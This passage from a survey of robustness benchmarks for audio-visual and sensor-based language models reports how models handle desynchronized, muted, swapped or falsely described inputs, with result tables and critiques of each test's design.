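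Tests of specialized models have similar gaps. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) uses Gaussian noise in its noise test and acknowledges that drift, clipping, calibration errors and misaligned clocks remain untested. *BioSync* (2026), which combines several kinds of wearable data, replaces one whole stream with strong Gaussian noise. The paper notes that this simulates complete disruption of a channel, not the gradual effects of a moving or loosening sensor. *A Unified Inertial Encoder for Human and Humanoid Motion* (2026) trains with a broader mix of noise, bias drift, vibration, impacts and changes in sampling, but its tests on a real robot use recordings without added faults, so they don't show how well the model handles them.

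The closest example of a test that separates sensor faults comes from robotics. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that control a robot arm using images, instructions and readings of the arm's own position. Like IMU data, these readings describe movement that a camera may miss. The study applied each fault separately, at three severities, and calculated how much of its original success rate each model kept.

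Noise in the estimated position of the robot's hand was especially harmful, leaving an average of 39% of the original success rate. The models differed in which faults they could handle. CogACT kept 71% of its success rate when position readings were missing but only 41% when the hand position was noisy. TBD-VLA kept 71% with noisy joint readings but only 38% when readings were missing, and almost nothing when that fault was most severe.

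## Can models tell when sound is late, missing or taken from another video?

Clock drift can also separate sound from picture, so that viewers see lips move before they hear the words. To desynchronize a clip deliberately, a tester replaces its soundtrack a(t) with

ã(t) = a(t − Δ)

and leaves the picture alone. The sound is late if Δ is positive and early if Δ is negative.

In SCEVAL, the test by Kang and colleagues described earlier, desynchronization changed accuracy by about 11 points, but a change in accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show whether a model detected the fault. Other testers ask models directly whether the sound is in time with the picture, whether there is any sound, and whether it belongs to the video.

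### How much delay do people notice?

The usual reference for human viewers is *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), a recommendation by the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for broadcasting. The recommendation gives average thresholds from viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia.

| | Sound early | Sound late |
|---|---|---|
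| Viewers notice the error from about | 45 ms | 125 ms |
| Viewers find it unacceptable from about | 90 ms | 185 ms |

The recommendation counts early sound as positive, the opposite of the formula above. People may tolerate late sound better than early sound because they are used to it, since sound from 40 metres away reaches them about 120 milliseconds after the light. The recommended test material is a newsreader whose lips are easy to see, so the thresholds may be wider for events with less precise timing.

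Many models receive too few frames to match this. At two frames a second, a sound that is 125 milliseconds late usually still falls between the same two frames. The tests below use much larger offsets, from half a second to 16 seconds.

### Three edits to the soundtrack

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, introduced a test called THUD. Its clips come from Oops, a collection of videos of accidents such as slips, skiing crashes and breaking objects. The picture in such clips strongly suggests a sound, so a model can describe a plausible thud without using the soundtrack. THUD leaves the picture intact and edits the sound in one of three ways:

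- **Shift** moves the soundtrack about two seconds later or earlier. The prompt asks whether sound and picture are synchronized and, if they aren't, for the direction and size of the offset.
- **Mute** replaces the soundtrack with silence. The prompt is "Describe the audio you hear in this video."
- **Swap** inserts the soundtrack of another video. The prompt asks for a description of what is visible and what is audible.

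The event labels come partly from models. Gemini identified the most prominent event in each clip and when it was visible and audible. GPT and Claude then located the event in a sequence of frames, and people checked the sound. A clip passed automatically if the visual times agreed within 0.8 seconds and the audio times within 0.5 seconds. People corrected or discarded the others. They also rejected swapped soundtracks that were obviously unrelated or too similar to the original, so the remaining swaps are fairly subtle.

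The next table gives accuracy in percent, first on original clips and then on edited ones. GPT-5.4 converted the models' free-form answers into labels.

| Model | Shift | Mute | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 → 46.5 | 100.0 → 13.4 | 93.6 → 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8 → 13.7 | 100.0 → 19.0 | 95.8 → 4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 35.9 → 26.8 | 66.2 → 4.2 | 88.7 → 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 → 1.4 | 95.1 → 0.0 | 75.4 → 37.3 |
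| Ming-flash-omni 2.0 | 54.2 → 20.1 | 95.7 → 54.9 | 90.1 → 15.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 → 9.9 | 99.3 → 2.1 | 89.4 → 15.3 |

Most of these percentages are consistent with a set of 142 source clips, each with one late and one early copy. With so few clips, differences of a few points between models mean little, but most of the drops are far larger.

### The habit of answering "synchronized"

Qwen3-Omni classified every original clip correctly, but only about 1.4% of the shifted ones. It called 98% of the shifted clips synchronized, although the offset was 16 times the human threshold for late sound. A model that always answered "synchronized" would score almost the same, with 100% on the originals and 0% on the shifted clips, so Qwen3-Omni's perfect score on the originals does not show that it can judge timing.

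A model can give this answer convincingly without any sound. Wen and colleagues also queried GPT-5.5, which received only frames because the interface they used did not accept a video's audio. For one clip whose soundtrack was 2.39 seconds late, GPT-5.5 replied that the impact sound lined up with the man's fall and that any offset was probably below 0.2 seconds.

Other models have weaker habits, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they detect timing well. THUD counts an answer about a shifted clip as correct only if the direction is right too. Gemini, Nemotron and Ming each named the wrong direction for another 19% to 22% of shifted clips. Adding these answers back gives the share of clips that each model called unsynchronized:

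- Gemini: 45% of the originals and about two thirds of the shifted clips.
- Nemotron: 64% of the originals and just under half of the shifted clips.
- Ming: 46% of the originals and about 40% of the shifted clips.

Gemini has some sensitivity to timing, though it also flags many intact clips as shifted. Nemotron and Ming flagged intact clips more often than shifted ones, so their answers provide no evidence that they can detect a shift. Wen and colleagues summarize each model by its average accuracy drop over the three edits. Nemotron does best on this measure, with a drop of 46.6 points, largely because its scores on the original clips were already low.

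Varying the offset also tests whether a model compares the audio and video, since a model that does should find large offsets easier to detect. On VGGSoundSync, a separate synchronization dataset, Gemini's accuracy rose with the size of the offset. Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o did well on synchronized clips but failed at every offset.

An independent test also found that open models did not reliably detect these faults. In *AVTrace*, Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues (2026) asked five open models whether sound and picture were synchronized in 1,000 clips. The faulty clips had offsets of at least half a second, replaced stretches of sound, or spliced recordings. The models scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, while always answering "no" would have scored 55.6% and always answering "yes" 44.4%. Two of the models received only the first 30 seconds of each clip and may not have received the faulty part,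 but Qwen3-Omni received whole clips and scored 43.5%.

### How much do the prompts matter?

The prompt for Shift asks about synchronization directly, but the prompts for Mute and Swap don't mention a possible fault, and "Describe the audio you hear" implies that there is audio. Gemini's fall from 100% to 13.4% shows that it usually invents sounds for a silent video when a user assumes the video has sound, but not how often it would recognize silence if asked whether the clip was silent. The wording can't fully explain Gemini's low score, because Ming recognized silence in 54.9% of the muted clips with the same prompt.

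The Swap score is harder to interpret because it measures whether a model reports a mismatch without being asked. If the picture shows a man falling off a skateboard while a woman on the soundtrack explains a recipe, a model could describe both accurately without mentioning that they don't belong together. The grading instructions would probably count this as a failure. Ambiguous answers also count as "synchronized", which lowers the scores on edited clips.

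*AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly whether short clips contained any of eight kinds of inconsistency, such as a voice that doesn't fit the speaker, background noise that conflicts with the scene, or an offset of up to three seconds. The models were given a definition of each kind. Half the clips contained an inconsistency, so guessing would score 50%. Even with these definitions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 69.7% and Qwen3-Omni 52.6%. Some of the faults, such as a voice that grows fainter while the speaker stays put, are subtler than THUD's edits, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't directly measure how much the prompt helps.

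AVID also shows how misleading an unbalanced test can be. Three quarters of its full-length videos contain an inconsistency, so a model would score about 75% by always reporting one and about 25% by never reporting one. Qwen3-Omni scored 75.3%, and the larger version of video-SALMONN 2 scored 25.0%. Gemini scored 84.9%, which is only about ten points better than always reporting an inconsistency.

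### Can training break the habit?

Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on edited clips in the ordinary way, then trained it on 10,000 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same clip. For a shifted clip, the preferred answer might put the visible fall at 5.0 seconds and the impact sound at 3.1 seconds, while the rejected answer calls them synchronized. For the original clip, the preference is reversed, so the model cannot be right on both clips by always giving the same answer. The pairs also included general questions about video, to keep the model from specializing too narrowly.

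Accuracy on THUD's synchronization test rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. The starting figure is the mean over one original, one late copy and one early copy of each clip:

(100 + 1.4 + 1.4)/3 = 34.3

Always answering "synchronized" would score 33.3%, so that habit accounted for nearly all of the model's original score. After training, the model could no longer have relied on a fixed answer.

Accuracy on VGGSoundSync, which was not part of the training data, rose from 36.8% to 56.4%, a gain of 19.6 points compared with 48.8 on clips like those in the training data. Some of what the model learned evidently transfers to other videos, but more than half of the improvement may be specific to THUD's clips and format. The reversed preferences also seem to matter less for transfer than the design suggests, because a simpler version that used the model's own mistakes as rejected answers reached 55.7% on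 VGGSoundSync.

The second stage was important for preserving the model's other abilities. A version trained only with ordinary fine-tuning on a similar mixture of data reached 76.1% on THUD's synchronization test, but its score on Video-MME, a general video benchmark, fell from 69.2% to 43.8%. The final model scored 70.1% on Video-MME.

Learning about timing barely helped the model detect muted or swapped sound, so Wen and colleagues had to add examples of both. The model then ranked second on Mute and first on Swap among the models compared, and its average gain over the three tests was 28 points. Wen and colleagues conclude that timing, presence and consistency are separate weaknesses. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have not yet run a full training study for Mute and Swap.

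Training has worked less well elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, on a mixture of seven timing tasks. Its accuracy on synchronization rose from 46.9% to 57.6%, only two points above the score for always answering "no".

### Exchanging windows of sound and picture

A model can always fall back on a habitual answer to a yes-or-no question about synchronization. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *SyncRA* by asking which scene is visible while someone speaks a particular phrase. The correct scene changes when the pairing of sound and picture changes.

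They chose 100 videos and marked four windows of equal length in each. Every window contains one phrase (P) and one scene (S). They then exchanged window 1 with window 3 and window 2 with window 4, in the sound, the picture or both:

| Version | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Scene during P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | P1, S1 | P2, S2 | P3, S3 | P4, S4 | S1 |
| Sound exchanged | P3, S1 | P4, S2 | P1, S3 | P2, S4 | S3 |
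| Picture exchanged | P1, S3 | P2, S4 | P3, S1 | P4, S2 | S3 |
| Both exchanged | P3, S3 | P4, S4 | P1, S1 | P2, S2 | S1 |

In one video, the phrase "until Christmas" (P1) is heard while the screen shows a bearded man outside a log wall (S1). Swapping only the audio or only the video pairs the phrase with a bedroom (S3) instead. Swapping both pairs it with the man again, about 46 seconds later than in the original.

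The joint exchange is a control for the side effects of exchanging a single stream, which creates new pairs but also adds abrupt cuts and puts the story out of order. A model that can match sound and picture might still give a wrong answer because the edited video is confusing. The joint exchange has the same cuts and moves the same windows but preserves the pairs, so a drop in accuracy there indicates how much harm the editing does by itself. It can also reveal whether a model changes its answer whenever a phrase moves.

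The table shows accuracy in percent for the models as released. The last column is the share of phrases for which a model answered all four versions correctly.

| Model | Original | Sound exchanged | Picture exchanged | Both exchanged | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 58.50 | 33.25 | 21.00 | 50.25 | 2.25 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 85.75 | 71.75 | 53.75 | 81.00 | 35.50 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 76.50 | 47.25 | 30.75 | 71.00 | 13.25 |
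| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 52.00 | 31.25 | 17.00 | 43.75 | 0.50 |

Exchanging both streams lowers Qwen3-Omni's score by 5.5 points, while exchanging only the sound lowers it by 29.25, so most of the larger drop must come from the changed pairing. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Qwen2.5-Omni and Nemotron do worse than chance when the picture is exchanged. This would happen if they often chose the scene that originally went with the phrase.

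The last column is the most demanding measure. A model that always chose the original scene would be right half the time but would never answer all four versions correctly. Random guessing would get all four right for 0.4% of phrases, about the same as Nemotron's score.

Exchanging the sound produces exactly the same pairs as exchanging the picture, yet all four models do worse when the picture is exchanged, so something besides the pairing must affect their answers. One possibility is that exchanging only the picture leaves the narration in its natural order, which makes it easier to guess the usual scene from the story. For example, a phrase such as "heart failure" suggests a picture of a heart, even when the screen shows something else.

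Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026), in *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, found a similar bias toward the original pairing in another model, OmniVinci. Each of their clips contains four actions and an added sound, and the model is asked which action takes place during the sound. They shifted the soundtrack by 4, 8 or 16 seconds so that the added sound coincided with a different action. OmniVinci chose the original action in 34.3% to 38.0% of cases and the new one in 22.7% to 29.4%. The added sound had no natural connection to the original action, so associations like the one between "heart failure" and a heart can't easily explain the preference.

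### Teaching a model what happens at the same time

SyncRA is also the name of a training method that Xu and colleagues designed for this weakness. It divides a video into short intervals of about one or two seconds. At one intermediate layer of the language model, it averages the audio vectors and the video vectors within each interval and projects both averages into a smaller space. The training then rewards the model for making simultaneous sound and picture more similar than sound and picture from different moments. For the sound in interval k, the loss is

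−log [exp(s_kk) / Σ_j exp(s_kj)]

where s_kj is the scaled similarity between the sound in interval k and the picture in interval j. A second term does the same from picture to sound. The average of these losses, multiplied by 0.1, is added to the usual loss for wrong answers. The method needs no new labels because the timing comes from the file, and it adds no work when the trained model answers questions.

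Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 9,500 questions raised the share of phrases that Qwen3-Omni got right in all four versions from 13.25% to 34.00%. With SyncRA, the share reached 62.50%. SyncRA improved the other three models by 5.00 to 10.50 points over ordinary fine-tuning. MiniCPM-o, which started out best, gained the least.

Training on correctly matched moments makes the difference. When Xu and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen3-Omni on mismatched intervals from the same video, it got all four versions right for only 31.00% of phrases. Yet it scored 78.78% on Daily-Omni, a benchmark of everyday audio-visual questions, while the version trained on correct matches scored 78.95%. A model can therefore do well on ordinary questions and still be seriously weak at pairing sound with picture.

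However, SyncRA teaches a different skill from the one THUD's Shift edit requires. Xu and colleagues delayed the soundtrack by two intervals and checked which picture each sound matched best inside the trained model. In 96.45% of cases it was the picture playing at the same time as the delayed sound, and in 0.01% it was the picture the sound had originally accompanied. This is correct for a question about what is on screen during a phrase. But to notice that a thud is late, a model must also recognize that it belongs to a fall two seconds earlier, so a model could score perfectly on the window test and still call a late soundtrack synchronized.

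Jeong and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The model processes each question with the original input and with three altered versions, in which the sound, the picture or both have moved. If z stands for the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens, the method replaces them with

z + (α/2)(z − z_A − z_V + z_AV)

where A, V and AV mark the versions with moved sound, moved picture and both. The formula favours answers that score higher when the streams are aligned than when they are not. As in Xu and colleagues' test, the joint version is there to cancel the effect of rearranging the content.

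The correction raised OmniVinci's accuracy on the added-sound questions from 44.3% to 49.8%, and on Daily-Omni by 2.2 points. It requires running the language model four times for every token, which is a lot of computation for such modest gains. Jeong and colleagues also chose α, the strength of the correction, by maximizing average accuracy on the same three benchmarks they used to evaluate the method, so the gains on new questions may be smaller.

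## Which stream does a model follow when another has been replaced?

The swapped soundtracks in THUD tested whether a model reports a mismatch. A tester can also replace a stream and then ask an ordinary question. If a clip shows a dog while a church bell rings, the right answer to "What do you hear?" is a bell. A model that answers "barking" has probably taken its answer from the picture.

### Choosing the replacement

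Suppose a clip shows a person setting a cup down gently, and we replace the soundtrack and ask a model whether the cup landed gently. What we can learn from the test depends on where the new soundtrack comes from.

A random soundtrack, such as a barking dog, creates an obvious conflict but is irrelevant to the question, so a model can ignore it and answer from the picture. RAVEN's Algorithm 1 draws its replacements at random.

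A soundtrack from the same category, such as another kitchen recording, is harder for a model to ignore because it fits the scene. A model that handles the dog sounds correctly may still be misled by the sound of a pan hitting the floor.

The tester can also choose which answer the replacement supports. If the new soundtrack comes from a clip in which a cup lands with a bang, the sound supports "no" and the picture supports "yes", so the answer indicates which stream the model used. If the soundtrack comes from another gentle landing, both streams support "yes". If the model then switches to "no", the swap itself disturbed it.

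SCEVAL includes a replacement probe with all three kinds, which Kang and colleagues call random, category-matched and answer-matched. They use answer matching to control for "answer-label leakage", presumably the risk that the replacement brings its own answer with it. For each case they record whether the response follows the replaced stream, the unchanged streams, or a prior that no stream supports. Their score for a stream m is

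T_m = (mismatched cases in which the answer follows m) / (all mismatched cases)

If a model gives the answer supported by the sound in 30 of 100 mismatched cases, T_audio is 0.30. Kang and colleagues report that models follow text, picture and sound at substantially different rates. They treat the score as a description of behaviour, not as evidence of how a model combines streams internally.

The score is clear only when each stream supports a different answer. A random replacement often supports none, and SCEVAL's questions draw on evidence from at least two streams. When two streams support the same answer, one response counts for both, and the scores need not add up to 1. A response can also happen to agree with a stream that the model never used. With neither picture nor sound, the 14 models still answered 41% of SCEVAL's questions correctly on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

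### MMA-Bench: one clip with two right answers

Chen and colleagues avoid most of these problems in MMA-Bench by using a simpler task. Each clip has two multiple-choice questions, one about the class of thing in the picture and one about the class of sound. The two answers are the same for an intact clip of a church bell but differ after a swap.

The clips come from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube videos. Chen and colleagues removed classes without a clear visible source, such as alarms. They kept a clip only if Qwen2.5-Omni-7B confirmed that the object was visible and the sound audible, and two researchers then checked the remaining clips by hand. This left 658 clips in 49 classes. Each clip also has a copy with a soundtrack chosen at random from a different class, so the two correct answers always differ.

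The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the matching soundtrack and then with the swapped one.

| Model | Question about the picture | Question about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 → 95.3 | 60.4 → 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 → 91.9 | 57.2 → 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 → 94.1 | 59.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.9 → 83.7 | 57.4 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 → 58.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 |
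| Video-LLaMA2 | 56.4 → 36.1 | 36.1 → 18.5 |
| ChatBridge | 51.6 → 54.7 | 41.6 → 7.1 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 → 29.8 | 13.1 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after training | 94.7 → 94.4 | 88.1 → 79.8 |

Without the special training, six of the eight models lose less than 10 points on the picture question or gain slightly, while all eight lose between 12 and 55 points on the sound question. Flash-Lite's 59.2% on intact clips overstates its ability to recognize sounds. Most of that score must have come from the picture, because it drops to 4.0% when the picture no longer reveals the answer, and guessing among 49 classes would score about 2%.

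The larger Gemini models respond to sound, unlike Flash-Lite and PandaGPT, which Chen and colleagues describe as "seeing without listening". When the soundtrack was silent, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the sound question with the pictured class for 95.6% and 91.8% of clips. With the genuine soundtrack, they gave that class for only 60.4% and 57.2%. Real sound therefore changed at least a third of their answers, mostly for the worse.

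(The silent-clip scores quoted earlier for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Flash-Lite are identical to their scores with matching sound, so the paper's text may have repeated the wrong figures. One of its tables gives Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 54.4% with silence.)

### A false caption can do more harm than a false soundtrack

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues left sound and picture intact and put a false caption before the question, such as "Video_caption: Vehicle" for a clip without a vehicle. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on picture questions and from 46.6% to 12.0% on sound questions. Both drops are larger than the drops from swapping the soundtrack.

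On questions about the picture, the caption affects stronger models less. Qwen3-Omni lost 0.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.9, compared with 16.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29.9 for ChatBridge. All four did worse on sound questions, by up to 22.7 points. The caption is a rather blunt test, though, because it names one of the answer options and the prompt doesn't tell the model to distrust it.

Chen and colleagues also found that text receives 81% of the attention weight in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56% in Video-LLaMA2. They take this as a sign that models over-rely on text. Without the caption experiment, this would be weak evidence, because the question and the list of classes are text and any model has to read them to answer.

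Qwen2.5-Omni-7B attends more to whichever stream the question is about, sound or picture, and this shift is larger when the two conflict. The model therefore reacts to both the question and the conflict, but not strongly enough to answer correctly. In Video-LLaMA2, the shift is about the same with and without a conflict.

### What does training on swapped clips teach?

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues took 1,207 intact AudioSet clips and made ten copies of each with unrelated soundtracks. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the two questions, repeating the intact clips so that intact and swapped clips appeared equally often. The model's accuracy on the sound question for swapped clips rose from 25.2% to 79.8%, far above that of every other model in the comparison.

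In a separate run trained on only half of the classes, accuracy on swapped soundtracks rose from 24.6% to 55.1% for classes absent from training, about as much as for the trained classes, so the model did not just memorize the classes. Training also made false captions much less harmful on picture questions, raising accuracy from 37.8% to 91.9%, although the training data contained none. On sound questions with a false caption, accuracy reached only 28.6%.

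On AVHBench, a separate benchmark of audio-visual errors, the model scored 49.57% at judging whether sound and picture match, both before and after training. This suggests that it learned a narrower skill, answering from the stream named in the question, which does not require detecting a mismatch with the other stream.

The trained model also failed to recognize a missing soundtrack. Chen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options and removed the stream that the question was about. When the frames were black, the model chose the new option for 90.3% of clips, up from 10.9% before training. It never chose that option when the audio was silent, down from 9.9%. The researchers attribute this to the model still inferring the sound from the visible object. But without the extra option, it named the pictured class for only 16.2% of silent clips, so most of its answers in that test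 must have had another basis.

Asking the trained model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on swapped soundtracks from 79.8% to 55.1%, possibly because the written reasoning starts by describing the picture.

### Shuffled music videos

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced streams in MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about videos of musical performances. They shuffled either the videos or the soundtracks across examples, so each question kept one of its own streams and received the other from a different performance. Because all the recordings contain music, these replacements are closer to category-matched ones than to pairing a dog's bark with a video of a kitchen.

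Shuffled video lowered accuracy substantially more than shuffled sound, even on questions meant to require both streams. To find out why, Fang and colleagues estimated how much each stream influenced the answers of three models, VITA-1.5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. Partial information decomposition splits that influence into four parts:

I(Y; V, A | T) = U_vis + U_aud + R + S

The left side is the information that video V and sound A together provide about the model's answer Y, given the question T. U_vis is the part that only the video provides, and U_aud is the part that only the sound provides. R is the part that either stream provides alone, such as the identity of a violin that is both visible and audible. S is the part that only the combination provides, as when a model has to see which player is on the left and hear which instrument is louder. Because Y can be right or wrong, the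 terms measure how much the streams influence the answer, not how much they help the model get it right.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

| Type of question | U_vis | U_aud | S | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| About the picture | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| About both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

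On questions about both streams, the video alone accounts for more than half of the estimated information, and the combined part S is small. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the video and rarely integrate it with the sound.

As the last column shows, removing the sound lowers the three models' accuracy by only 1.6 to 4.0 points on questions that supposedly need it. Either the models barely use the sound, or many of these questions can be answered without it, in which case shuffling the sound could hardly lower any model's accuracy. On questions about sound, removing it lowers accuracy by 13 to 26 points, and the two streams have roughly equal influence. A model's reliance on the picture evidently varies with the question.

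The estimates need some caution. The four terms for questions about both streams add up to about 2.4, but the paper's prompt templates offer at most four options, and a choice among four can carry at most 2 bits of information. R is also almost zero throughout, which is surprising for music videos, where the same instrument is often both visible and audible. The method approximates a missing stream with random vectors, which may distort the results. The shuffling experiment does not depend on these estimates.

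### False details in the question

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) left both streams intact and put the contradiction in the question. Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film scenes of one to five minutes, each with two ordinary questions and two misleading ones. One question asks for the colour of a woman's dress and mentions in passing a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. In the misleading version, the shirt is blue. In another pair, the misleading question replaces a delicate string melody with a loud drumbeat.

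Each question has four ordinary answers and two further options, one for when the visual detail in the question is incorrect and one for when the audio detail is incorrect. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. For misleading questions, the first figure is for options in a fixed order and the second is for shuffled options.

| Model | Ordinary questions, fixed order | False visual detail rejected | False sound detail rejected |
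|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.3 | 6.8 / 2.9 | 0.0 / 1.7 |
| OmniVinci | 73.4 | 6.6 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 66.7 | 16.0 / 13.3 | 0.6 / 3.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 55.4 | 9.0 / 6.9 | 6.6 / 4.9 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 71.9 | 9.0 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 3.3 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.4 | 13.8 / 9.3 | 0.6 / 9.3 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 68.2 | 16.2 / 11.1 | 0.0 / 15.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 43.6 | 72.8 / 43.5 | 23.6 / 30.5 |
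| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0 | 94.0 / 91.9 | 48.6 / 56.1 |

Seven of the nine models accept nearly every false detail. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini reject far more, but they also reject many correct questions, which is why their scores on ordinary questions are low.

When the options are in a fixed order, every model rejects false claims about sound less often than false claims about the picture. When the options are shuffled, this gap remains large for Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Gemini. For five others it is at most two points, and Video-SALMONN-2 rejects false claims about sound more often. These figures don't quite support Nguyen and colleagues' statement that the gap persists in every model after shuffling.

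Answering a misleading question can be reasonable. The woman's dress is red whatever the man is wearing, so a person might answer "red" without correcting the mistake about his shirt. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting the question isn't the only acceptable response, but note that options for doing so are always available. They also tried prompts that warned of a false premise or asked directly whether the premise was accurate, but none solved the problem.

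### Do the models register the contradiction?

Nguyen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from a model's internal vectors whether a question contained a false detail. The classifiers were right for 76.5% to 86.0% of questions about the picture and 64.9% to 78.8% of questions about sound. These ranges exclude Baichuan-Omni-1.5, whose near-perfect result the researchers consider uninformative.

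Part of this comes from the wording, because invented details differ statistically from real ones. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 73.4% for the picture and 71.4% for sound. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed whatever was predictable from the text in the models' internal vectors and trained new classifiers on the rest. These reached 76.7% to 80.7% for the picture, so the vectors seem to encode visual contradictions that the models' answers leave out.

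For sound, the scores ranged from only 65.0% to 69.5%, below the text-only classifier for all seven models. The data contained two ordinary questions for every misleading one, so if these scores are plain accuracy, a classifier that always predicted "ordinary" would reach 66.7%. In that case, the vectors may contain hardly any sign of the sound contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues call the evidence for sound weaker and add that false sound details tend to be more abstract, such as a style of music instead of a colour, which could make them harder to check.

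The researchers also used a classifier's output to raise the scores of the two rejection options. This raised the eight open models' average accuracy across ordinary and misleading questions from 38.0% to 53.0%. Most models lost accuracy on ordinary questions, but when the loss was limited to three points, the average gain was still 9.9 points. The internal signal is therefore useful, though it may include clues from the wording as well as from the film.

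### Visual dominance, reliance on text, or uninformative sound?

These results have at least three possible explanations. A model may follow the picture even when it has recognized the sound. It may give text more weight than either. Or the picture may be more informative in the data, so that relying on it is sensible and replacing it hurts performance more. Chen and colleagues suggest a variant of the third explanation, that current models represent sound poorly and so follow the stronger visual signal.

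MMA-Bench can partly separate preference from poor recognition because it also includes sound questions paired with black frames. The table shows percentage accuracy on the sound question.

| Model | Matching picture | Black frames | Conflicting picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.6 | 33.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 57.4 | 44.7 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after training | 88.1 | 82.5 | 79.8 |

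Replacing a matching picture with black frames removes a helpful clue and lowers both untrained models' scores by about 13 points. Replacing the black frames with a conflicting picture shows the harm done by the conflict, a further drop of 9 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 30 for Qwen3-Omni. Poor recognition cannot explain Qwen3-Omni's larger drop, because it recognizes more sounds on its own yet is misled more often. Visual dominance is the better explanation for that model. Results from IMAVB also support this, since removing the video raised Qwen3-Omni's rejection of false sound details by 14.4 points.

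Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's main problem was recognition. Training more than doubled its accuracy with black frames, which accounts for most of its improvement on swapped clips. Some of that gain may come from learning how AudioSet's labels are used.

Reliance on text explains why false captions hurt performance, and probably much of the failure on IMAVB. It cannot explain why a swapped soundtrack hurts performance more on the sound question than on the picture question, because the two prompts are nearly identical and neither reveals the answer. If anything, a model that answers both with the pictured object gives too little weight to the word "sound".

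For MUSIC-AVQA, the larger loss from shuffled video could reflect either visual dominance or questions that depend more on the picture. To tell these apart, a tester could select questions that a model answers equally well from the sound alone and from the picture alone, then replace each stream with one that supports a different answer. If the model still followed the picture more often, it could not be because the picture was more informative.

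## When does a changed score show a fault in the model?

Noise, jitter and swaps can change which answer is correct, as reversing the door clip did. A tester therefore has to check whether the reference answer is still correct before attributing a drop in score to a fault in the model.

### Which answer is correct after the perturbation?

| Perturbation | The answer should stay the same | The answer should change | The model should say it cannot tell |
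|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The evidence is still perceptible, such as the click of a cup under mild hiss. | The noise adds content. With traffic mixed in, the answer to "Do you hear traffic?" becomes "yes". | The noise hides the only evidence. The hiss drowns the click, and the cup is out of view. |
| Reversal | Order is irrelevant, as in "What colour is the door?" | The question is about order. "Opens" becomes "closes". | Reversal destroys the evidence, as in "What did the speaker say?" |
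| Sensor jitter | The movement is much larger than the error, as in "Is the person running or sitting?" | Rarely, and mainly for questions about the readings themselves, such as their maximum. | The error is as large as the movement, as with a slight tremor of the hand. |
| Swap | The question needs only the intact streams, such as the cup's colour after a change of soundtrack. | The question is about the replaced stream, as in "What do you hear?" | The question needs the original stream, as in "Did the cup land gently?" when the picture doesn't settle it. |

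The column that applies depends on both the question and the perturbation, so a tester has to check the reference answer to each question.

In some cases the correct answer is arguable. If a clip of someone putting down a cup is played backwards, "picks it up" describes what the clip shows, while "puts it down" describes what the person actually did. A viewer who notices the reversal could defend either answer, so the question has to specify whether it is about the clip as played or the original action.

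Scoring against the original answers is especially misleading after a video swap. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions about what a video shows, and the replacement videos support each option equally often, whatever the original answer was. One model uses the video and answers 90% of the questions correctly. Another ignores the video and answers 40% correctly from the wording of the questions alone.

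| Accuracy (%) | Original video | Swapped video, old answers | Swapped video, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that watches the video | 90 | 25 | 90 |
| Model that ignores the video | 40 | 40 | 25 |

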